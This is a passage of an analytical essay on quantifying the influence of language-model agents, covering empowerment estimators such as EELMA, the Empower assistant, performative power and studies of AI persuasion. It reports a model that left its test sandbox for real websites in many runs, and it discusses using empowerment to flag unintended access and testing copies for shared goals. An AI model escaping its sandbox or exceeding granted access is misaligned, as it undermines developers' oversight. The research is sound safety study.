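Channel capacity assumes that each input leads to each output with a fixed probability. For a language-model agent, these probabilities can change, because its surroundings include websites that change their layout, other agents that learn, and people who read what it writes. A capacity that was correct when it was calculated may therefore be wrong a few days later.

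The environment can also react to how the agent chooses its actions. Shannon's formula assumes that the channel stays the same however often the sender uses each input. To achieve 1,661 bits per email, an agent would have to send random strings of tokens, and a spam filter that learns from its mail would soon block them. Choosing inputs in the way that maximises the formula would therefore change the channel that the formula assumes is fixed.

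The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Of the 42 papers on training methods that Zhang examined in full, 24 proposed ways to handle the fact that the same text can lead to different behaviour in the environment. Zhang also proves that a log of text, actions and outcomes may not show even whether an action helps or harms. To illustrate the idea behind the proof, suppose an agent looks after a server with a warning light that comes on every other day on average. The agent restarts the server only when the light is on, and the server works every day. The log records the restarts but not the light, so it can't show whether restarting helps or harms the server.

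| | Restarting the server | Leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Always works | Fails on days with a warning |
| World 2 | Fails on days without a warning | Always works |

Restarting every day instead of never would raise the share of working days from 50% to 100% in world 1 and lower it from 100% to 50% in world 2. The two worlds produce identical logs, so nobody could tell them apart from the logs alone.

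The remedy is to intervene. Zhang shows that one can estimate an action's effect by restoring the same state before each alternative and keeping everything else the same. This is possible but difficult for a program in a sandbox (a test environment sealed off from the outside), because giving the model the same text again doesn't restore the software it was using, or even the exact internal state from which it was writing. For an agent that emails people, nobody can restore the state, because the recipient has already read the first message.

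### Notes that outlast a session

Language-model agents often keep notes in files because the model doesn't remember earlier sessions. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of an agent's memory can be in its environment. In its experiments, simple learning agents searched for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent that could see the shortest path marked on the ground collected more reward with 16 adjustable numbers per action than an agent that couldn't see the path did with 64. The paper also proves that some observations make part of an agent's history redundant. For example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded doesn't need to remember having seen it unfolded.

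The empowerment formula doesn't specify whether an agent's notes file belongs to the agent or to its environment. If the file is part of the environment, every note is an effect on the world, so an agent that only writes notes to itself has high empowerment. If the file is instead part of the agent, notes count only when they change what the agent does elsewhere.

The answer also affects how long the agent's influence appears to last. Suppose an agent writes a plan on Monday, and a new session of the same model carries it out on Friday. If both sessions are one agent, Friday's work is a later action by that agent. If each session is a separate agent, the influence of Monday's agent lasted four days after that agent ended, as with the trust deed. The delayed capacity C(m,k) treats these cases differently because the m steps of action would include Friday only in the first case.

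### A number for one test environment

A defender of empowerment can reply that it was always relative to a chosen sensor and horizon, and nobody concludes from this that it is meaningless for robots. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* treats the boundary problem similarly, allowing practitioners to choose any consistent and useful framing.

Empowerment can be well defined for a language-model agent in a fixed test environment. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that when the environment is itself a program, one can check what an action did by running it, without interpreting language. Suppose a developer makes a copy of a web shop with ten on-or-off settings. The agent can change at most one setting per tool call, the sensor reads only the settings, and the developer resets the copy after every run. With ten or more calls, the agent can reach all 1,024 combinations, so its empowerment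 is exactly 10 bits. With five calls, it can reach 638 combinations, or 9.3 bits. If the developer locks four of the settings, ten calls give 6 bits.

With such figures, the developer can rank sets of permissions by capacity or, like Song and colleagues, rank models by effective empowerment. These comparisons require the environment to stay fixed, which isn't guaranteed when agents can edit it or browse outside the sandbox. In Song and colleagues' tests, one model left the sandbox and reached real websites.

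Under this reply, empowerment is no longer an absolute measure of reach. Ten bits in the web shop can't be compared with ten bits in somebody's inbox, even though the unit is the same. The developer could raise the web shop's figure to 20 bits by adding ten settings that nothing depends on and allowing more calls. Even the ranking of two agents can reverse between environments. An agent that can only send email has more empowerment than one that can only edit files if the sensor reads the inbox, and less if it reads the disk.

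A robot's empowerment also depends on what one chooses to measure, but the problem is milder because a robot has a body, and its position is an obvious choice. On a grid, one can also convert the number of reachable cells into a distance. Tool calls have no such geometry. An email to the next desk and an email to another continent each take one call, so one can't calculate a distance from the number of bits or steps.

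### Transfer entropy and Markov blankets

Computing transfer entropy doesn't require a maximum or a list of possible actions, but it does require two records with a common step and a rule for when two states are the same. Goodall and colleagues measured it between speakers using the exact words of the reply, one token at a time. Measuring the listener's decision once per message would have given a different figure. In the server example, the transfer entropy from the agent to the server is 0 in both worlds, as it was for the perfect thermostat.

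A Markov blanket is hard to draw around a language model. If the tokens it reads are sensory states and the tokens it writes are active states, then its own earlier output is both, because the model reads that output too. A notes file that the agent and its users both edit is neither, because states on both sides of the boundary influence it. Moving the file inside the boundary leaves the same problem for the next shared document.

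## Estimating empowerment from language-model transcripts

The original definition takes a maximum over every text an agent could write, so it reveals little about any particular model. Effective empowerment omits this maximum, and researchers can try to estimate it from records of what an agent did. Song and colleagues built an estimator called EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents). They hope it can track an agent's general ability without anyone having to write tasks and grade results.

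### One action and a random later moment

EELMA considers a single action, A_t, and the state k steps later. The delay k is random, and longer delays are less likely:

E = average over states s_t of Σ_k (1 − γ) γ^k I(A_t ; S_{t+k} | s_t)

The average is over the states the agent visits, and the agent follows its usual policy throughout. With γ = 0.9, the value Song and colleagues used to calculate maximum empowerment in one of their games, the average delay is 9 steps. Because the formula measures the effect of a single action, it comes closer than n-step empowerment to measuring how long an effect lasts.

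Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this quantity to track ability. They adapt a proof by Vivek Myers and others that the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the agent's average reward. An agent with high effective empowerment must then do well on average, although one with low effective empowerment may do well too. The proof assumes that rewards favour no state over any other, that the agent can reach every state and that γ is close to 1. People who use a website usually want only a few of its possible states, so the proof is at best a rough guide.

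### Two scores and their difference

Counting how often each action leads to each state doesn't work for transcripts, just as it doesn't for conversations. EELMA works like this instead:

1. From each transcript, take an observation, the action that followed it and an observation from a random later step.
2. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained language model produces. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
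3. Train a network to pick the true later observation out of a batch of candidates, given only the present observation. The network gives each candidate a score.
4. Train the network to do the same when it also has the action.
5. For each true later observation, take the score with the action minus the score without it. The average of these differences is the estimate.

Suppose an agent on a shop's home page clicks "Orders" half the time and "Settings" half the time. Each click leads to the right page 90% of the time and to the other page otherwise. Order pages make up 5% of later observations in the transcripts. If the agent clicks "Orders" and reaches an order page, the ideal score is log₂(0.9/0.05), or 4.17, given the click and log₂(0.5/0.05), or 3.32, without that information. The difference is 0.85 bits, and the 5% cancels out because it appears in both scores. If the click leads to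 the wrong page, the difference is −2.32 bits. The average difference is 0.531 bits, the same as for the unreliable switch.

The cancellation is only exact if both scores have the right overall level, and training doesn't ensure this. Adding 0.3 to every candidate's score doesn't change which one the network picks, so nothing corrects the error. If this happens only to the scores with the action, the estimate is 0.3 bits too high. Song and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and write that it disappears at the best solution as the number of candidates grows. But adding a constant to every candidate's score doesn't change their training objective, no matter how many candidates there are. An error of 0.3 bits would matter, since their average estimates for websites are between 0.36 and 0.71 bits.

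The estimate can also be negative, although true mutual information can't be. Knowing the action never makes an ideal observer's predictions worse on average, but a network that has learned the probabilities imperfectly from a limited sample may predict worse with the action than without it.

Even with perfect networks, EELMA can count correlation as influence, as transfer entropy can, because it leaves out the agent's task, which affects both its present and later actions. Suppose half the runs are about refunds and half about changes of address, and the agent begins each run by clicking a broken button labelled "Refunds" or "Addresses". The click reveals the task, and therefore which page the agent will later reach by another route, so it carries 1 bit of information about that page without affecting it. Conditioning on the task would remove this error, but an agent that always handles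 the same task in the same way would then score zero, even if its actions had large effects.

### Tests in two games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in games small enough for them to calculate effective empowerment directly. The games were text versions of a grid world, where GPT-4o-mini (2024) moved among boxes on a 5-by-5 grid, and the Tower of Hanoi, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) moved four discs between three rods (81 possible arrangements). Across states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the directly calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical order.

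The estimate also varied in a way that made sense. On the grid, it was lowest when fixed boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when the agent had a way out, and highest when it could push the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the estimate was higher when the discs were on different rods than when they formed one stack, because more moves were possible.

To test whether varied wording would make the estimates less accurate, Song and colleagues had a language model describe the same states in many ways. Counting failed because it treated each new sentence as a new state. EELMA's root-mean-square error was 0.048 bits per state in the grid world and 0.127 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.302 and 0.438 for counting. But an appendix reports that EELMA's average estimate for the reworded Tower of Hanoi was 0.025 bits, when the true value was 0.295. That average is off by 0.27 bits, which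 is impossible with a root-mean-square error of 0.127 unless the two figures weight the states differently.

Removing the instruction to reason in writing before each move lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The available moves were the same, so influence capacity hadn't changed, but the model used less of it. Letting the model see its last three steps raised effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Average reward generally moved in the same direction as effective empowerment.

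### Tests on websites

Song and colleagues ran their more realistic tests on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. They tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B) and one from 2025 (o3). The table shows the three OpenAI models. Each cell lists effective empowerment in bits, then discounted reward, which gives less credit for successes that take more steps.

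| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (code hosting) | 0.42; 0.032 | 0.51; 0.063 | 0.38; 0.035 |
| Reddit (forum) | 0.42; 0.015 | 0.71; 0.054 | 0.39; 0.032 |
| Shop administration | 0.36; 0.046 | 0.46; 0.069 | 0.36; 0.060 |
| Shop | 0.50; 0.070 | 0.69; 0.066 | 0.55; 0.059 |

Song and colleagues report rank correlations between empowerment and reward of 0.83 to 0.94 for the first three sites and a flat relationship for the shop. The high figures call for some caution because they match the linear correlations for the three models in the table, which are 0.94, 0.86 and 0.83. The rank correlations for those models are 0.5 for GitLab and Reddit and 1 for shop administration. Each site also has only three or four models, which is very few for estimating a correlation.

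The choice of reward also affects the estimate. On Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14%, yet o3 had little more than half of GPT-4o's effective empowerment. Discounting puts GPT-4o ahead because it succeeded in fewer steps. The estimate therefore seems to track how few steps an agent takes to succeed better than how often it succeeds.

When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation fell to 0.39. If the combinations were independent, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in seven. Simpler measures, such as the number of different states an agent visits, did worse, with correlations from −0.38 to 0.16. The correlation fell partly because the sites differ in how much there is for an agent to reach. The lowest score in the shop is almost as high as the highest score on GitLab.

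### High scores without competence

Song and colleagues suggest that, in the shop, the agents could already reach the pages they needed but failed at the reasoning the tasks required, such as working out a price range. If so, effective empowerment measures whether an agent can reach a state, but not whether it knows what to do there.

Qwen2.5-32B did poorly on the Reddit tasks but had about as much effective empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test environment, mostly for the real Reddit website. Its clicks determined which outside pages it reached, so it had genuine influence, at least over its own browser, but this didn't help with the task. The behavior might still matter to safety researchers, because an agent that leaves its test environment is a concern whether or not it completes its tasks.

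A more serious fault is that varied errors can raise a model's estimated empowerment. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with software tools. On the airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. On the retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, smaller models had higher effective empowerment because they invented a variety of invalid tool calls and the system returned a variety of error messages.

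*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the empowerment score rises when the next states are diverse and falls when they are unpredictable given the action. Suppose a weak model handling a shop's orders makes 16 different invalid calls equally often, and each produces its own error message. The messages are diverse but fully predictable from the calls, so the model scores 4 bits, although no customer's order has changed. A model that always makes the one correct call scores 0. The error messages record the agent's own actions, and such a record inflates empowerment in any environment. Computing the score from the shop's database instead of the replies would remove these 4 bits.

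Even with a database, the score wouldn't measure competence. An agent that reliably cancelled the wrong orders could score as highly as one that cancelled the right ones, just as the buttons that opened the next room's door scored as highly as the working ones.

### Logging in

Effective empowerment was more informative about a single important action. Song and colleagues turned off the automatic log-in to the shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never succeeded, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 runs.

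Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords, at 0.154 and −0.112 bits, but not statistically significant for usernames, where only 22 entries were invalid. Song and colleagues point out that a correct username gives no access without the right password. The negative scores are estimation errors and probably mean that the true influence of an invalid entry was small.

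Neither typing action earned any reward, so a task score would have missed this influence. Song and colleagues propose using empowerment estimates to flag moments when an agent gains access to more than its developers intended. That seems reasonable for kinds of access that already appear in the transcripts. The networks learned what a valid password leads to from runs in which the agent logged in, and they would have had no such examples for a new way of gaining access. The result isn't evidence that GPT-4o sought power, because its task required logging in and the published prompt gives the address of the page with the credentials.

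### Training an assistant to empower its user

A language model can also be trained to increase the empowerment of the person it assists. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) introduces Empower, a method for training assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write too much, and a programmer who accepts a long suggestion then has to find and fix any part based on a wrong guess about what they wanted.

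In this method, the state is the text of the program so far, and the person's action is the text they type next. The assistant should write the next few words when they are obvious, because the person would convey little information by typing them. It should stop and let the person decide when the program could continue in several ways.

A language model estimates what is obvious. To prepare the training data, Ellis and colleagues cut an existing program at a random point and compute the probability that the model gives to the actual continuation, one token after another. They keep the longest continuation for which

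−log₂ π̂(continuation | program so far) < η

and train the assistant to produce it. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6. The probability of the whole continuation is 0.91 after three tokens and 0.55 after four. With η = 0.32, it has to stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to stop after the third token. With η = 4, it only has to stay above 1/16, and the suggestion can continue. The model doesn't see the programming problem, so it can't use the programmer's goal to predict their choices.

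The method needs no human ratings, but its measure is only loosely related to empowerment. Ellis and colleagues use the unpredictability of a person's next token as an upper limit on that person's effective empowerment over the future text. The limit equals the effective empowerment because the future text includes that token. Someone typing at random would therefore count as highly empowered. The method relies on the programmer having a real decision to make wherever the program is hard to predict.

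Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 programming problems, using language models as the programmers. The programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens. The table compares Empower with the best of the other assistants, which were either untrained or trained on continuations whose length did not depend on how predictable the text was.

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Solved with Empower | Solved with best alternative |
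|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The standard errors are between one and about two percentage points, so only the fifth row is inconclusive. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over one kind of trained assistant, but no comparison in its tables exceeds 191%.

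In a double-blind study, 18 people spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, one trained with Empower and the other a model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Of the participants, 78% said they would prefer to use the Empower assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and its suggestions were about half as long.

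This is fairly good evidence that people like an assistant that stops when it is unsure. It is weaker evidence that the assistant gave them more control, because the study reports preferences and typing, not how many problems people solved. All the experiments also used short competitive programming problems, which involve fewer decisions than a large software project.

### Estimators from 2026

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) returns to maximum empowerment and estimates it from recordings of simulated robots. The method trains 50 "skills", ways of behaving that should lead to distinguishable futures, and predicts where each would lead by linking recorded transitions. The resulting maps are plausible, with high empowerment near a ball that a robot could kick and low empowerment at the entrance to a teleporter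 that sends it somewhere random.

Garg and colleagues also adapted EELMA's pair of scores to their robots for comparison. The adapted scores captured the broad pattern but were noisy. Their own method also failed when they kept the skills too close to the recorded behaviour. The map then showed a hole exactly where the ball was, because in that recording the robot did little near the ball except dribble it. A record can support an estimate of influence capacity only if it contains enough varied behaviour. Garg and colleagues had to judge the maps by eye, since nobody can compute the true maximum in such environments.

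Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to seek states from which they could carry out many skills. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents learned to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appear. The researchers counted only the agent's inventory when measuring empowerment, because otherwise a skill that made the agent hungrier or less healthy would also have counted as control.

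Neither of these estimators has been applied to language models, and no rerun of EELMA on newer language models appears to have been published by December 2026. EELMA's results might not carry over to much stronger agents. If an agent always completes a given task by the same efficient route, its actions vary only with the task. With ten equally likely tasks, its choice in any state can carry at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and two such agents would get the same score even if their other abilities differed greatly.

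### The horizon and the world that the estimates cover

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) notes that the discount factor sets the timescale of this kind of measure. With γ = 0.9, about half the weight falls on the first seven steps and 95% on the first 29. A step in WebArena is one browser action, and successful runs took 14 to 22 steps on average. The estimates therefore cover part of one browsing session, and the transcript omits anything that happens after the run ends.

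The score also doesn't show how long influence lasts within that period. Suppose one agent's actions carry 1 bit about the next state and nothing about later ones, while another's carry 0.1 bits about every future state. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives both agents 0.09 bits. Estimating the information separately for each delay would distinguish them and could give a half-life, as in the example of the switch, provided the tasks didn't act as a common cause.

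The estimates capture an agent's influence in space only where it affects the text the agent reads next. Moving to another page counts as a change of state even though the website itself is unchanged, so an agent that browses a thousand articles can outscore one that deletes a customer's account and never looks at it again. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also misses influence on what others believe and do. The Empower method is limited to a single program file and a horizon of one token.

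## Influence through human readers and wide deployment

When a chatbot answers a question about pensions, the only computer record it changes is its own transcript, but the reader may move their savings because of the answer. EELMA does not count such effects, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. One way to include them is to place the sensor where it records what happens after the reader acts, which makes the reader part of the channel.

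### The reader as a channel

The path has four stages: the text T, the reader's state of mind R, what the reader does D, and the later state of the world W. If each stage affects only the next, the data processing inequality gives

I(T;W) ≤ I(T;D) ≤ I(T;R)

Suppose an assistant recommends pension plan A or plan B with equal probability. The reader comes to prefer the recommended plan with probability 0.6. They join the plan they prefer with probability 0.75 and otherwise join the other plan, for example because a form was lost or a spouse objected. The reader therefore joins the recommended plan with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. One reader in ten later switches to the other plan.

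| What the sensor reads | Probability that it matches the recommendation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The plan the reader prefers | 0.60 | 0.029 |
| The plan the reader joins | 0.55 | 0.0072 |
| The plan the reader has five years later | 0.54 | 0.0046 |

These figures are tiny compared with the 1,661 bits that a text of 100 tokens can carry. They also make weak effects look weaker than they are, because the number of bits is roughly proportional to the square of the shift in probability. If readers followed the assistant with probability 0.525, its effect on their choices would be half as large, but the number of bits would fall to a quarter.

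### The same advice to a million readers

Now suppose a provider runs the assistant for a million readers and gives them all the same recommendation. The recommendation has only two possible values, so the million choices together can't carry more than 1 bit of information about it. The first 1,000 readers' choices carry more than 0.99 bits, and the other 999,000 add almost nothing. But if the provider switches its recommendation from A to B, the expected number of people who join plan A drops from 550,000 to 450,000.

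If the assistant instead tosses a separate coin for each reader, the million choices carry about 7,200 bits. Reversing all the recommendations would again change about 100,000 choices.

| What the provider sends | Bits | Choices changed by reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation to one reader | 0.0072 | 0.1 on average |
| The same recommendation to a million readers | At most 1 | About 100,000 |
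| A separate recommendation to each of a million readers | About 7,200 | About 100,000 |

Bits measure how many distinct messages get through, which has little to do with how many people a message affects. Measuring breadth also requires counting the people or outcomes that would be different if the text were different.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a quantity of this kind for digital platforms. They wanted regulators to be able to judge a firm's power over its users without first settling which market it competes in, which is notoriously hard for a search engine or a video site. They define performative power as

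P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of users and F is the set of changes the firm could make to its system. z(u) is some fact about user u under the present system, z_f(u) is the same fact if the firm makes change f, and dist is a measure of how different the two are. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.)

For the pension assistant, let z(u) be the probability that user u joins plan A. If the assistant now recommends A to everyone and the provider can switch it to B, the switch would lower every user's probability from 0.55 to 0.45, so P is 0.10. Because P is an average, a firm with ten users can have the same P as a firm with a billion. Multiplying P by the number of users gives the 100,000 changed choices. P also depends on the starting point. If the provider now recommends A to a random half of its users, it can move the average by at most 0.05 in either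 direction.

Because P is a maximum over possible changes, it measures influence capacity, as empowerment does. The effect of any single change is a lower bound on P, which makes P much easier to estimate. Hardt and colleagues took their lower bound from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per search. If a search engine can swap the top two advertisements for everybody, its P is therefore at least 0.0048. Advertisements in the second slot got only about 0.023 clicks per search, so this is an increase of 21%. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of this field, notes that the measure can also be used in retrospect to quantify what a firm's conduct did, in which case it measures exerted influence.

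A regulator could apply the same method to a language model provider. U would be the provider's users, F might contain a new default answer or a different order of recommended products, and z could be what they buy. The provider would give a random sample of users the changed model and compare their purchases with everyone else's.

The result would depend heavily on F. If F contains every model the company could release, it includes one that insults its users, so P would mostly measure how many of them leave. The researcher also has to decide how long to wait before recording z, as with the delay k in C(m,k).

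The lower bound from search advertising assumes that what one user sees has no effect on other users. This would often be false for a chatbot, because people forward answers and talk to their neighbours. If everyone who changes pension plan leads an average of 0.2 others to do the same, the 100,000 changed choices become 125,000, and an experiment on a small sample of users would miss the extra 25,000 or wrongly count some of them in the comparison group.

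In the theoretical part of the paper, users adapt to a rule that a firm sets, as video makers adapt to a ranking. A monopoly has the most power if it can tailor its decisions to each user. Better alternatives reduce its power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. This last result depends on users recognising the better offer and switching to it.

### How far a conversation moves its reader

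In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much text from language models changes political opinions. They ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model instructed to argue for one side. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved the average rating by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

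In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against skilled people who could win cash prizes. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. The debaters lost even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. AI apparently won because it wrote far more, averaging 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it no longer beat debaters who had since received extra coaching.

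These points are averages on a scale and can't be converted directly into a number of people. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If an effect kept 40% of its strength each month, about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, far less than the 14% that remained in that comparison. The two figures come from different models and questions, but they suggest a rapid early loss followed by a slow one, which a single half-life can't describe.

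Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured how text affects people's actions in a study of 14,779 people in the UK. A model tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, which meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In a comparison with expert canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children, AI increased donations to the charity by 21.3 pence per pound available and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

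In the petition experiments, the chatbot versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the conditions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signatures increased mainly among those who did.

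So a researcher can't multiply a measured effect on opinion by the typical rate at which people act on their opinions, as in the pension example. The inequality holds if R is the reader's whole state of mind, but a questionnaire records only a small part of it. A supporter who signs because a chatbot asked has changed their behaviour without changing their recorded opinion.

All these experiments probably overstate what an ordinary chatbot does. The researchers paid people to take part and told the models to persuade them, and the median conversation in the comparison with experts lasted 14 minutes. In a 2025 study of voters by Hause Lin and colleagues, AI moved Americans' preferences between presidential candidates by a couple of points. Scientific American reported that this is still substantially more than would be expected from campaign advertisements. Participants in that study knew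 the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ, according to Nature Asia (2025).

### Writing assistants and borrowed words

A text can also influence people who never asked for advice. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people who wrote with an assistant that suggested opinionated continuations. Earlier experiments had found that such suggestions can shift what people write and the attitudes they later report. Participants in this study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but their choices were limited to the ideas the assistant offered.

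The finished text then reaches other readers. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people each wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a political proposal, then edited an AI version until it reflected that opinion. The two versions gave a separate group of 10,017 readers systematically different impressions of the writers and their views, though the readers didn't know which paragraphs came from AI. The writer's approval of a text therefore doesn't remove the assistant's effect on its readers.

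Single words are easier to track than opinions. "Delve", which earlier versions of ChatGPT used unusually often, became more common in scientific abstracts and peer reviews soon after the chatbot's release in late 2022. This could mean that scientists were pasting in its text. Speech is better evidence, since a word used in unscripted talk has presumably entered the speaker's own vocabulary. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) used 1,407,131 podcast episodes. It compared each word typical of ChatGPT with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same course before the release. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the release, and the paper reports a measurable influence on speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) tracked 34 words associated with AI in popular science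 and technology podcasts, mostly from 2019 to 2021 and from 2023 to 2025, and also reports traces of them in speech.

A synthetic control can rule out a trend that affects all the words alike, but it can't show whether a speaker got "delve" from ChatGPT or from a colleague who uses ChatGPT. Both count as influence of the model, but an experiment that varied one person's access would detect only the first. GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for the word. If people say it less in the coming years, the model was probably sustaining the habit, and if they don't, the word now spreads without the model's influence.

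### The number of readers

OpenAI had passed a billion users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and has since reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, so the number of people is lower by an unknown amount.

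If one account in a hundred asked ChatGPT about the same political question in a given week, that would be 12 million conversations. The canvassers in the comparison with experts had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, so this would equal about 1,200 such careers. If a slant in the answers changed one decision in a hundred, it would change 120,000 decisions. Both shares are invented, and the second could easily be ten times too high or too low for any real question.

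The number of readers may matter more than the skill of the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in how many people it reaches than in how much it persuades each one. Tailoring a message adds little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, giving the model information about the participant added 0.4 points to an effect of roughly 10. In *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people over several sessions with a chatbot, two forms of personalisation at first made them less likely to take its advice. The 7,200 bits in a million separate recommendations are therefore a poor guide to how much more a provider could achieve by tailoring them.

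### Sharing the cause

Suppose a charity worker asks a chatbot for a fundraising letter, and a reader sends ten pounds. The reader would have given nothing if the worker hadn't asked for the letter, if the developer hadn't built the chatbot, or if the letter had been written without the chatbot and been too dull to work. The reader could also have thrown the letter away. The worker, the chatbot, the developer and the reader therefore each made a difference of ten pounds, which adds up to forty, although the charity received only ten. The same problem arose with the hallway lamp, where two switches each got credit for the lamp's only bit.

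An experiment can show what happens when one contributor changes and the others stay the same, though it can't divide the ten pounds among them. The 2025 persuasion experiments did this for several contributors. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, but that OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points, which is attributable to the developer. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive, which is attributable to whoever writes the instructions. The size of AI's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a neutral chat, but it added only 4.6 points if a campaign would otherwise have hired elite debaters.

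A randomised experiment can measure a text's effect on readers without having to subtract anything for their own judgement. It compares everyone who received the text with everyone who didn't, so readers who considered the argument and rejected it have already lowered the average. Readers' judgement is the usual reason for not counting such effects at all, and it does influence how persuasive a text is. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased.

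Readers' judgement is also a weaker safeguard against false claims than people may assume. In the comparison with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This casts doubt on how well competition would limit a model provider's performative power, because users who can't recognise slanted advice won't switch providers to avoid it.

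### Many copies and one goal

A provider runs a popular model as many copies, each handling its own conversations. Because the copies have the same weights, they can all recommend plan A without exchanging any messages. If a million people get that advice, it can look like a coordinated campaign from outside.

A wide effect is therefore no evidence of a wide goal. The word "delve" entered the speech of people across the world, but it is hard to believe that any model, or anyone who trained one, intended that. In each conversation, the model may have been aiming only to write a tidy paragraph.

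To test for a shared goal, an experimenter could change something that matters only to the total. For example, the experimenter could tell some copies that plan A has 49% of the market and others that it has 20%, in a setting where market share makes no difference to the user. A copy trying to help its own user should give the same advice in both cases, while a copy working towards a majority for plan A has a reason to push harder at 49%. This is the same kind of intervention as the map of corrections, but here the experimenter disturbs the total.

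The size of an agent's influence also depends on what counts as one agent. Reversing the advice changes a tenth of a choice on average if the agent is a single conversation, and 100,000 choices if it is the set of weights behind all the copies. The provider has this larger influence too, since it decides which weights to run, and it may well have goals on that scale. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could flow to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if everyone had equal access to it, because suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for.

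### Whether to count it

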